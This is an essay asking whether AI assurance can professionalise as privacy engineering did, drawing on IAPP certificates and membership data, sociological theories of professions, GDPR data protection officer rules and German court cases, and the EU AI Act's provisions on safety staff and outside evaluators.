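# Can AI assurance become a profession the way privacy engineering did?

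## What privacy engineering, AI assurance and a profession are

Privacy engineering means designing and building computer systems to handle personal data within stated limits, for instance by collecting only certain fields or deleting a record after ninety days. It is distinct from advising on privacy law. AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence on whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, meets stated requirements, and reporting that judgement to others.

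Privacy engineering and AI assurance are both recent as paid work. In 2010, a researcher wrote that there "doesn't yet appear to be such a thing as a privacy engineer". *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025), which quotes that remark, reports interviews with 27 of them. Between about 2000 and 2020, privacy work in companies grew from a side task of lawyers and security staff into an occupation with an association, certificates and shared methods. European law came to require privacy officers, and companies that failed to protect privacy faced fines. AI assurance is younger, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that the British sector had more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. Whether AI assurance can follow the same path depends on what people in each field do and on what turns an occupation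 into a profession.

### The jobs inside each field

Few of the first privacy staff chose the work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Career Choice in the AI Age*, an essay by a practitioner, describes company lawyers who worked on contracts or intellectual property until their employers "volunteered" them for privacy. Engineers and project managers came later. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Careers in Privacy* now lists seven career areas, from handling individuals' requests about their data to representing the company before regulators.

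A privacy engineer changes the system itself. A privacy lawyer interprets statutes for the company and handles the legal side of a data breach, and a compliance manager checks whether teams follow the rules. A chief privacy officer is an executive whom a company chooses to appoint. European law requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on and monitors data protection and whose independence the law protects. The term "the privacy profession" tends to blur these jobs. *50 Shades of the Privacy Profession*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that a description fitting the chief privacy officer leaves out many technologists, engineers and security staff.

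Even the title "privacy engineer" covers different kinds of work. Some of the people whom Samarin and colleagues interviewed wrote code and reviewed system architecture, while others mostly gave advice. They all worked out what legal rules required of a product. They also distinguished themselves from security engineers, who keep intruders out. A company can secure a database against intruders and still use the data in ways it promised not to. The interviews reflect the view from large American technology firms, since half the participants worked for organisations of at least 100,000 people and most lived in California.

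AI assurance has a similar range of roles. An evaluator designs and runs tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor examines a system or an organisation against set criteria and reports a conclusion. A governance manager, inside a company that builds or buys AI, writes the internal rules and decides who must approve a launch. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses "governance" more broadly, for all the laws, policies, institutions and norms that shape decisions about AI. A safety engineer works inside a laboratory, often at a frontier developer, which is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Several laws define this group by training compute and revenue. Part of a safety engineer's job concerns alignment, which is whether an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

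The jobs in the two fields correspond only partly. The privacy engineer's nearest counterpart is the safety engineer at an AI laboratory, because both build things. Evaluators and auditors judge what other people have built, often for a reader outside the company. A third-party auditor neither works for nor answers to the organisation being audited, though that organisation usually pays the fee. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the British market, according to the UK government, and developers and users of AI do much assurance work themselves.

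### An evaluation, an audit, a certificate and an accreditation

Suppose a company called Tern sells clinics an AI system that drafts replies to patients' messages. Tern's engineers give it 2,000 made-up messages, 200 of which describe an emergency, and count how often the drafts tell the patient to seek urgent help. The drafts do so for 188 of the 200 emergencies, or 94%. This test is an evaluation, which measures the system's performance but doesn't establish whether 94% is good enough.

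A chain of clinics then asks for an audit. It sets two criteria: the system must catch at least 98% of emergencies in messages that Tern's engineers have never seen, and a named clinician must review every miss. An outside firm writes new messages, repeats the test, reads the review log and interviews the clinician. It reports that Tern meets the review criterion but fails the detection criterion. The audit includes an evaluation, but it also needs criteria and a signed conclusion.

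Tern improves the system and now wants something to show every customer. It pays a certifying body to examine how the company manages AI risks against a published standard, and the body issues a certificate. Because this certificate concerns the organisation, a clinic can infer from it that Tern has procedures for testing its products, but cannot infer the detection rate. If one of Tern's staff had passed an examination in AI auditing, her certificate would concern her and would go with her to her next employer. "Certified" therefore means little unless the reader knows what or who holds the certificate. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines certification to cover both cases, since an independent body may attest that a product, a service, an organisation or an individual has met objective standards.

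Accreditation is the level above certification. In Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether a certifying or testing body is competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS would never look at Tern's model. The clinic trusts the certificate because UKAS has accredited the certifier. But a competent, accredited certifier can still be working from a standard that leaves out the one thing the clinic cares about.

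People in the field use these words more loosely. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a British government team, uses "bias audit" for a test that submits two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compares the outputs. Under the stricter usage, that test is an evaluation until someone sets a criterion and reports the results against it. *AI System Evaluations*, from NTIA, the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, uses "evaluation" as a general term for audits, impact assessments and pre-release certifications.

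Registration puts practitioners on an official list, and licensing requires them to prove their competence before they can practise. Either can be compulsory, which matters for American rules on AI auditors.

### What sociologists mean by a profession

In everyday English, almost any respectable job can be called a profession. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, reserve the word for an occupation that has convinced others, especially the state and the public, to grant it that status and the benefits that come with it. Its members, rather than their employers or customers, largely decide what the work is, how to do it and who does it well.

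Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People start doing the work full time, training follows, and practitioners form an association, win a licensing law, and then adopt a formal code of ethics. Newer occupations often depart from this order, which Wilensky attributed to struggles over power and status.

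Wilensky thought that completing the steps was not enough. In the older model of a profession, members exercise their expertise autonomously and follow a "service ideal", putting the good of those they serve ahead of their own gain. He expected very few occupations ever to reach the authority of medicine or law. From data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, he also concluded that bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy, and that an orientation towards clients undermines the control colleagues have over one another's standards. Both conclusions are awkward for AI assurance, because safety engineers are employees of the laboratories and third-party auditors depend on fees from the companies they examine.

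Privacy has completed only part of Wilensky's sequence. It has full-time work, training and an association, but nobody needs a licence to practise. Of the 27 people in the study by Samarin and colleagues, 60% belonged to the privacy association and 48% held its certificate for technologists. Those without one or the other were still doing the job. The percentages may well be high for the field, since the participants were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts.

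The privacy profession lacked a code of ethics too, at least when the IAPP took up the matter around 2016. Its *Should the privacy profession adopt a code of ethics?* reports several reasons. Lawyers already have a code, which binds them to their client, normally the company rather than the person whose data it holds. Software engineers also have their own codes. Tracy Ann Kosa, who had spent twenty years in privacy, compared the work to a doctor's because the public relies on both to understand something too complicated for it to grasp. Aurélie Pols, an adviser to the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that a doctor's allegiance is to the patient, and asked where a privacy professional's allegiance lies. Her objection applies equally to an auditor paid by the developer.

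So when people call privacy a profession, they use the word in a weaker sense than they do for medicine. They mean an established occupation with recognised expertise, which anyone may enter. That is also the sensible target for AI assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) uses "professionalising" in roughly this sense, for a field that adopts training or certification and perhaps also codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices.

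Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) turned attention from the steps to the contests between occupations. They compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to a task, as psychiatrists and social workers did over the treatment of mental illness. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008), Abbott notes that beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write a code of ethics, but neither makes a profession, because "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". His example is medicine, which had taken over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children by redescribing them as medical conditions. Work can also lose its professional status. A later review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, recounts how librarians turned cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, into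 work for a lower, clerical grade by writing down its rules.

Privacy has had contests of this sort. In *Stretch goals for privacy lawyers*, Fleischer (2013), himself a privacy lawyer, argued that lawyers were becoming central to the leadership of privacy work, partly because legal privilege lets them discuss problems with a company in confidence. He added that this might not be the best thing for privacy. Privilege gives lawyers a strong claim to the task, but it is a rule of evidence and has little to do with knowing more about privacy. A decade later, the parties seemed to have settled on a division. *Unpacking Expertise in the Privacy Tech Industry* (Grover, 2024) drew on 29 interviews and 18 days of observation at industry conferences, and found expertise split into technical, legal and operational domains. The split allowed lawyers and technologists to keep their standing even though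 neither group was certain what "privacy" or "compliance" meant.

Muzio and colleagues place Wilensky with theorists who explain professions by their function in society and Abbott with those who explain them by power, but the two have similar views on knowledge. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) wrote that the most original theme of his 1964 article was that the best base for professional authority is knowledge that is neither so general that laymen already have it nor so narrow that it is "easily programmed". AI assurance could fail either way, because any consultant can give general advice on responsible AI and a script alone can run a fixed set of test questions.

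### Five questions for each case

From these accounts come five questions that one can put to any occupation of this kind:

1. Are there certificates, and do employers or customers rely on them?
2. Does the law require organisations to appoint an officer for the task?
3. Do practitioners share tools and methods, so that two of them would approach the same job in much the same way?
4. Is anyone liable when the work is bad or missing?
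5. Is there knowledge that lets a practitioner reach a verdict and defend it to a competent critic?

Certificates are the voluntary substitute for the licence in Wilensky's account. When a legislature makes an officer compulsory, it directly awards jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. Shared tools put expert knowledge in a form that people can teach. Neither account, as described here, includes liability, but a company that faces none has little reason to listen to its privacy engineer or its auditor.

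The IAPP, the privacy association, argues for a profession of AI governance and gives its own list of what that involves: specialist knowledge, credentials, regulatory recognition, and norms and ethics. The list omits liability, and the IAPP offers training and certificates, so it stands to benefit from such a profession. Its account of how the privacy field grew is still useful. It reports that the field was already expanding, but that nothing prepared it for the demand that came once regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people.

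Privacy engineering itself has a weak record of reaching defensible verdicts. Almost all the engineers in the study by Samarin and colleagues said that their employers judged their work informally. Some said their employers went by the absence of incidents, which is hard to credit to any one person. A senior developer told Grover that they felt unable to certify their own product's compliance because it passed signals to other companies' systems, and what happened there was "completely opaque to us".

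Privacy engineering could grow anyway, because an engineer who removes a data field or shortens a retention period has done something useful even if no one can prove that the whole system complies. An auditor, by contrast, provides only a verdict. When NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible without agreed criteria. NTIA advised that until consensus standards exist, evaluators should show their work "so that they too are subject to evaluation".

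## The privacy association and its certificates

Companies appointed privacy officers before any association existed to train them. In 1991 Acxiom, an Arkansas firm that trades in consumer data, made Jennifer Barrett its chief privacy officer. She was one of the first on record, according to *A Call for Agility* (2010), the tenth-anniversary history of the privacy association, IAPP. A handful of credit-reporting agencies and financial institutions also appointed privacy officials. Agnes Bundy Scanlan was running a department of 200 people at Fleet Bank when its human resources director encouraged her to apply for the privacy officer's job. She replied, "What's that?", according to McGrail's *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*. She took the job, with a team of three including herself, and became the first chair of the association's board.

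The IAPP attributes the demand for privacy professionals mainly to the web, which made personal data easy to collect, and to a series of laws between 1995 and 2003. A European directive restricted the transfer of personal data out of Europe, and the US Congress passed separate laws for health records, banking and children's data. Although Europe had legislated first, most privacy professionals in the first decade worked for North American organisations. The law had created privacy posts in Europe but had not given the people in them much standing. Bojana Bellamy, then at the consultancy Accenture, told the IAPP that European companies had employed privacy staff for ten years, but often in the legal department or middle management.

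### From 100 members to 90,000

The association dates from 2000. In December 2002 it was still called the International Association of Privacy Officers and had just hired J. Trevor Hughes, who still led it twenty years later (Bryant, *Celebrating 20 years*). Hughes came from the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group for online advertising companies. According to figures Hughes gave Computerworld, membership nearly doubled in the two years after January 2017, as companies prepared for and then came under the GDPR, Europe's general privacy law.

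| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 100 | McGrail |
| December 2002 | 300 | Bryant |
| December 2009 | about 6,000 | IAPP |
| January 2017 | about 25,000 | Computerworld |
| Within two years | about 45,000 | Computerworld |
| December 2022 | more than 75,000 | Bryant |
| December 2025 | more than 90,000 | IAPP |

All these numbers come from the association or its chief executive, and they are counts of members rather than specialists. The 30,000th member, who joined in 2017, was a project manager at a telecoms association in Brussels. She had no formal training in data protection and handled it alongside her main job.

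### What an exam tests

The association launched its first certificate, the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), in 2004. It tests knowledge of privacy law and comes in regional versions. According to Saunders in *IAPP Certifications Granted ANSI Accreditation Under International ISO Standard*, a certificate for people who manage privacy programmes (CIPM) followed in 2013 and one for technologists (CIPT) in 2014. The technologists' exam therefore came ten years after the first law exam. In its 2010 history, the association still described the privacy engineer as a role that "may materialize" by 2020.

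In 2015 the association applied for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The American National Standards Institute granted it for four certificates: the CIPM, the CIPT, and the European and American versions of the CIPP. Hughes told Saunders that the association had left out the Canadian and US-government versions because too few people had taken those exams to provide the statistics needed to validate them. The standard also requires the association to keep its training staff apart from its examiners, so instructors know which topics an exam covers but can't see the questions.

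Accreditation therefore gives an employer some assurance that the exam is consistent and that the people selling the course aren't leaking the answers. The exam covers only topics on a list drawn up by a board of practitioners. The technologist's exam costs $550 and has 90 multiple-choice questions to answer in two and a half hours, according to IAPP's *CIPT Exam*. Scores run from 100 to 500 and the pass mark is always 300, but this doesn't mean 60% of answers must be correct. In an invented example from the candidate handbook, 50 correct answers out of 75, or 67%, earn the passing score of 300, and 51 earn 308 (IAPP, 2025). The association advises at least 30 hours of study, and anyone who fails can pay to try again after seven days.

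To hold the certificate, a candidate who passes the exam must also join the association, for $295 a year, or pay a $250 maintenance fee that covers two years. With the maintenance fee, the exam and the first two years cost $800 before any training. Holders must also earn 20 credits of continuing education every two years, according to IAPP's *Certification Maintenance Fee*, and they report many of these themselves. The standard for a credit can be low. For example, Bryant's article celebrating Hughes's twenty years in charge is eligible.

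None of the three main certificates requires experience. The association has a separate title for experienced practitioners, Fellow of Information Privacy, which requires three years in a job at least half devoted to privacy and the names of three peers as references. A multiple-choice question can show that a candidate knows people may remain identifiable after a company deletes their names from a file, but not that she would find the copy on a colleague's server that still has the names, or persuade a product manager to delete it.

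The certificate also leaves open Aurélie Pols's question about where a privacy professional's allegiance lies. Every holder signs a code of conduct, which the IAPP prints in the handbook. The code requires honesty, courtesy and competence, and forbids using the certificate in a way that would bring the association into disrepute. It contains no specific duty to the people whose data the holder handles. Candidates also promise not to contribute, for three years, to a competing certificate, which protects the association's business but has no obvious public benefit.

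### How many hold one, and what they earn

More than 41,000 people hold an IAPP certificate, according to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*. The association had awarded 100,000 certificates by December 2025, but some people hold several and others have let theirs lapse. Even if every holder were a member, about half of IAPP's members would have no certificate.

*Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), the association's pay survey, drew on answers from more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries. At least 77% of them held an IAPP certificate, so the sample evidently leans towards people who have invested in the association's products. Median base pay across privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity roles was $139,000, and the middle half earned between $94,000 and $192,000, according to IAPP's infographic of the results. The median was $112,000 in Europe and $190,000 in North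 America. Chief privacy officers averaged $280,000. People who worked only on privacy had a median of $123,000, compared with $169,700 for those who combined it with AI governance.

Certificate holders earned more, and people with several certificates earned more again. The association had found the same in 2015, when it called certification the strongest indicator of higher pay. Kanthasamy and Jones say their results don't prove cause and effect, though they conclude that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable. Differences between employers could plausibly explain the pay gap too, since a large American company pays more than a small Spanish one and is also more likely to cover the exam fee. The survey shows that certificates are common among well-paid privacy staff, but not whether a certified candidate would do the job better.

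### Slower hiring, then smaller teams

The number of members kept rising after growth inside companies had begun to slow. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) surveyed more than 670 IAPP members for the *Privacy Governance Report 2024* and found that privacy teams had grown by 5.7% over the previous year, compared with 6.3% in the 2023 survey and 11.7% in 2022. Growth slowed because hiring fell. New arrivals dropped from 22.7% of staff to 13.7%, while departures also dropped, from 11% to 8%. Some 57% of respondents reported no net change in their team's size. The median privacy budget was $375,000 in all three years, yet 80% of respondents said their team had taken on duties beyond privacy, most often AI governance.

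More recent figures are worse. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, put the median privacy team at nine people in 2024 and eight in 2025. Its 2026 survey of more than 1,800 respondents found a median of five (ISACA, 2026). Half of the respondents expected a smaller privacy budget within twelve months, and 47% said they had too few technical privacy staff, while 37% said the same of legal and compliance staff. The median could have fallen because more small companies answered, but with budgets also under pressure, at least some of the drop probably reflects real cuts.

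These surveys have a more basic limit as evidence that privacy work succeeds, which is that the IAPP is reporting on its own field through its own members and has an interest in the answer. The IAPP concedes in its 2024 report that no metric measures compliance perfectly, and it uses the confidence of privacy staff as a substitute. In that survey, 91% were at least somewhat confident that their organisation complied with privacy law, but 44% said it had not effectively built privacy into its products from the start, and only 26% thought the budget sufficient. Someone outside the occupation would have to establish whether this work changed what companies did with data.

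### Did privacy officers change their companies?

Two studies of privacy management inside companies, about a decade apart, gave very different accounts. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, by Bamberger and Mulligan, was the first sustained study since 1994 of how American companies manage privacy. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as industry leaders. Bamberger and Mulligan largely agreed with critics that American privacy statutes were weak and confusing, but they found a more demanding standard taking hold inside companies. Regulators, campaigners and the press had put pressure on companies, and the new privacy professionals had helped turn that pressure into a different way of thinking about privacy.

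Under the older approach, a company gave notice and obtained consent. A supermarket could sell records of its customers' purchases once they had clicked "agree" on a policy that mentioned the sale somewhere. Under the approach Bamberger and Mulligan described, the privacy officer asks whether the sale would violate customers' expectations, even if they clicked "agree". An officer who can ask this while a product is still being designed has real influence.

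The researchers then extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told Solove, a privacy law scholar, that they had also interviewed regulators, as well as engineers and others in the same firms. Mulligan put the total at "scores of interviews". Bamberger and Mulligan found in *Privacy on the Ground* that companies in more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended towards compliance processes and did less to embed privacy in their practices.

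Interviews with admired leaders are useful for learning what the best privacy offices do, but they are poor evidence of what is typical. The researchers were also close to the occupation they studied. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, thanked the IAPP for help in developing the project, and Mulligan contributed to the association's 2010 history. This is a reason to look for evidence from people in less senior roles, who had less to gain from describing the job as a success, though it doesn't discredit what the officers said.

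Ari Waldman, a law professor with a doctorate in sociology, based *Industry Unbound* (2021) on nearly four years of interviews, surveys, observation and internal company documents. Paul Ohm, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, counts 125 interviews and notes that Waldman also sat in on product design meetings. Many of the interviewees were software engineers. Waldman concluded that even employees who considered themselves privacy advocates ended up serving their companies' interest in collecting data.

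On this account, it begins with how the task is defined. If privacy means giving users control, a page of settings counts as an achievement, however much data the company still collects. An acquaintance at Facebook told Waldman that his job was to make the company "do right by you and your privacy", and pointed to the privacy settings as evidence. Waldman then asked about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users without their knowledge. He asked whether Facebook's lawyers hadn't argued that those users consented when they accepted the terms of service. The man replied that nobody always lives up to their standards.

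Companies also confine privacy staff to narrow specialities, so few of them see a whole product. Staff learn to limit their objections for fear of losing their place in the discussion, a habit that Waldman calls the "access trap". This matters for the earlier study because a chief privacy officer who keeps her place by rarely objecting might sincerely describe herself to an interviewer as influential.

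Waldman attributes the law's failure to correct this to "legal endogeneity", in which the companies subject to a law come to determine its meaning. The statute is vague, so a company responds with visible measures such as training courses, audits and written assessments. Other companies copy them. Regulators and judges then accept the measures as proof of compliance, and the company has little reason to do more. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argued that these symbolic measures were taking the place of real protection.

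The association's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* found that the average organisation completed nearly 5,000 privacy tasks in 2023, including 2,972 responses to individuals' requests about their data and 393 privacy impact assessments. Some of this work helps people, such as those who ask for a copy of their data and get it. But a company could complete all 393 assessments and still launch every product as planned.

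Despite their different conclusions, Bamberger, Mulligan and Waldman all regard consent and user control as weak protection. They disagree about vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that flexible rules let capable officers develop standards stricter than the statute, and they warn reformers not to constrain that flexibility. Waldman argues that companies use it to adopt definitions that suit them. Some of the difference must come from whom they interviewed and when. The finding on France and Spain also makes it harder to simply choose one account over the other, because Bamberger and Mulligan saw compliance processes there instead of the embedded practice they had hoped for, and they associated those processes with more detailed rules.

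Neither side could observe what the same companies would have collected without privacy staff. This leaves room for Solove's view, in his introduction to TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, that privacy programmes are generally good but Waldman's criticisms still need an answer. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Privacy officers probably did stop or soften some products, especially in companies whose leaders already wanted them to. Waldman's fieldwork makes it hard to believe that they could often do so against their employer's wishes.

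Waldman proposes organising privacy workers as a counterweight to corporate power, and he raises the possibility of a union. The IAPP offers its members training, contacts and a certificate that they can take to another employer. These make it easier for members to resign over a bad product, but don't give them the authority to stop it.

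## The officer European privacy law requires, and what its AI law requires

European privacy law requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and forbids them from telling the officer how to do the job or dismissing them for doing it. A certificate can't give someone this standing. The EU's AI law, which the same institutions wrote a few years later, creates no such post.

### From German law to the GDPR

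The requirement to appoint a data protection officer comes from Germany. Under the Federal Data Protection Act of 1977, a company that regularly employed at least five people to process personal data by computer had to appoint one. The officer reported directly to the owner or the board and took no instructions on how to apply data protection expertise. The company could not penalise the officer for doing the job. The threshold was ten people in 2018, and Germany raised it to twenty in late 2019.

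Most of Europe was slower to require such an officer. The 1995 directive let governments exempt companies that had one from notifying the regulator about their data processing, but it didn't oblige anyone to appoint one. A regulation of 2000 required the EU's own institutions to have one. Many member states still didn't require one when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, according to *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national privacy regulators coordinate their work.

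The American counterpart is weaker. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires health insurers and most hospitals and doctors to designate a privacy official to develop and carry out their privacy policies. This gives patients and regulators a named contact, but the rule sets no qualifications or reporting line for the post and no special protection against dismissal, so the official is no more independent of management than any other manager.

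### An adviser without a veto

Under Article 37 of the GDPR, every public body needs a data protection officer, except courts acting in their judicial role. So does any organisation whose core business involves regular large-scale monitoring of people, or large-scale processing of criminal records or sensitive data such as health records. Tern, the invented company whose software drafts replies to patients' messages, would probably need one. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one.

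Article 39 sets the officer's minimum tasks. The officer advises the organisation and its staff on their legal duties and monitors whether they comply, which includes staff training and audits. When asked, the officer also advises on impact assessments, the written risk analyses required before certain uses of personal data. Finally, the officer cooperates with the regulator and acts as its contact point.

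Article 38 protects the officer's position. The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and provide the resources for the work. It must ensure that nobody instructs the officer about the tasks. The officer must report directly to the highest management level, and may be given other work only if it creates no conflict of interest.

The officer has no veto. Suppose Tern's product team wants to train its next model on patients' messages, and the officer advises that the law doesn't allow it. The team can't order her to change her advice, and Tern can't dismiss her for giving it, but Tern's managers can overrule her and go ahead. They are legally responsible for that decision, and her remaining influence comes from her access to the board and her contact with the regulator.

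### Two dismissals in Germany

Two German cases that reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified how far the ban on dismissal protects officers. In one, a company called Leistritz appointed its head of legal affairs, LH, as data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice because it planned to outsource both her legal work and its data protection. German law allows an employer to end an officer's contract only for "just cause", a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower courts held that a reorganisation was not such a reason.

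The GDPR forbids only dismissals on grounds that relate to the officer's tasks. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that national law may protect officers more strongly, provided it doesn't force a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or fails to do the work properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, followed that ruling in August 2022, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported. In *2 AZR 225/20* (2022), the court also found the burden on employers proportionate.

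LH's protection therefore came from German law. In a country without a similar rule, an officer in her position would have to show that the reorganisation was really a response to her work, which is difficult when the company has a plausible business reason. But some German lawyers had argued that the stronger rule puts companies under economic pressure to keep an officer long-term once they have appointed one.

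The second case concerned conflicts of interest. FC had worked for X-FAB Dresden since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. From June 2015 he was also data protection officer for X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries. In December 2017 the companies removed him from that post at the request of the data protection regulator in the state of Thuringia. They repeated the removal as a precaution on the day the GDPR took effect.

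In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU confirmed that a data protection officer may hold another job, as long as it doesn't involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. National courts must judge each case on its facts. The CJEU added that a national rule that kept an officer with such a conflict in post would undermine the GDPR.

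X-FAB then won in Germany. The works council decides which employee data to request from the employer and how to process it, and the chair represents the council in carrying out those decisions. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023), chairing the council is therefore typically incompatible with being the data protection officer. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could be the officer. On the same day, it confirmed in *9 AZR 621/19* (2023) that Germany's special protection against removing the officer is compatible with EU law.

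FC's other job was to represent the staff, not to sell a product as an executive might. He still lost the post, because he would have been reviewing decisions he had taken part in. An AI laboratory that applied the same test couldn't let the engineer who designed a model's safeguards judge whether they were adequate.

### What regulators found in 2023

The GDPR created far more posts for data protection officers than the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) expected. In 2016 the IAPP forecast that the law would require at least 75,000 officers worldwide. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered one, according to IAPP research cited by the EDPB. The number of officers is smaller because one officer can serve many organisations.

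In 2023, 25 regulators took part in a coordinated investigation into what these officers could do in practice. All but the Polish regulator used a common questionnaire or one based on it. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed replies, a response rate of 28%.

Despite their number, the replies are limited evidence. Organisations describing their own compliance sent 15,108 of them, and officers sent only 2,382. The EDPB warned that organisations may have presented themselves favourably. Some authorities sent anonymous surveys to thousands of recipients, while others questioned a small number in formal investigations, where the answers about compliance tended to be more positive. One authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257, but the EDPB's averages and medians give each authority equal weight.

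Officers were less positive than organisations. Among organisations, 61% said they followed their officer's opinions very well, while 47% of officers said their opinions were followed very well. Similarly, 55% of organisations said the officer always had enough information, compared with 40% of officers. Part of the gap could reflect differences between countries, since only two authorities surveyed both groups, but it is in the direction one would expect if organisations overrated themselves.

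Many officers had little time for the job. In the median country, 46% worked as officers full time and 34% served several organisations. Resources were worse in government, where the post is almost always compulsory. In the four countries whose regulators surveyed private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient. In the six whose regulators surveyed public organisations, the average was only 66%. Public-sector officers were also about half as likely to have a budget (27% against 57%).

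The findings on independence are more troubling because some describe apparent breaches of the law. In the median country, 14% of respondents said their officer received instructions on how to carry out the tasks, and in eight member states the figure exceeded 20%. On average, 17% didn't expect the officer to report to top management at all, and a further 45% expected a report only once or twice a year.

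Conflicts like FC's also appeared common. In seven member states, more than a fifth of respondents said that the officer was part of the organisation's highest management. In the median country, 17% said that the officer took part in decisions about processing personal data. A third said that the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, although the law makes the organisation responsible for these and gives the officer only an advisory role.

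At most 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an organisation had dismissed or penalised its officer for doing the job. This could mean that the protection works, but most of the replies came from the organisations that would have carried out any reprisals. Waldman's "access trap" suggests that officers may face few reprisals because they rarely object. Organisations could also ignore an officer's advice, and in the median country only 35% of respondents said that the organisation always recorded its reasons for doing so.

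The EDPB called the results "encouraging" in the press release for its *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), but acknowledged that too many officers lacked what they needed. Ten national regulators thought the results broadly satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient.

An organisation that breaks the rules on officers risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement had been uneven before the survey. Belgium's regulator issued eight decisions about officers between April 2020 and August 2023, and France's regulator ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer. The Dutch regulator had mentioned the officer's position in several fines but had never issued a separate decision about it. In some countries, regulators can't fine public authorities.

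Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, nearly abolished the post. A government bill would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" from senior management, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The bill would have made it normal for the officer to sit among the decision-makers, which the EDPB treats as a warning sign.

### Who is responsible for safety under the AI Act

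The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

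The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to appoint a protected safety officer. Article 17 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles make people responsible, but neither bars the employer from instructing them or guarantees them access to the board.

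The code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and its signatories promise to define who oversees the risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate.

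A signatory can meet this commitment by following a model arrangement in the code, in which a board committee oversees the risks and at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company handles them. That executive must not also be in charge of research or product development. Like the rule in *X-FAB*, this keeps the person who monitors the risk away from the decisions that create it. But the executive is part of management, and the code doesn't stop the chief executive from instructing or replacing that person.

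Staff who speak out have some protection, but it is narrower than a data protection officer's. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, and the code lists the absence of retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture. If Tern's safety lead thinks that a 94% detection rate for emergencies is too low and asks for another month of testing, she is giving professional advice and may not be reporting a breach. The GDPR protects Tern's data protection officer when she gives equally routine advice about patients' data.

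Some organisations may make their existing data protection officer responsible for AI too. The EDPB anticipated that officers would take on new roles under the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act, and warned that keeping up with these laws could take more training time than many officers receive. The GDPR protects officers when they monitor the use of personal data, but it doesn't clearly protect them when they judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that judgement may involve no personal data.

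### Outside evaluators and assessors

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers may do this testing themselves, but signatories to the code promise that qualified independent evaluators will also test the model. A company can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

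The drafters evidently expected that qualified evaluators might be scarce. They described the qualification as expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and mentioned no licence or professional certificate. The company therefore decides who is competent to test its model, though the regulator may later disagree.

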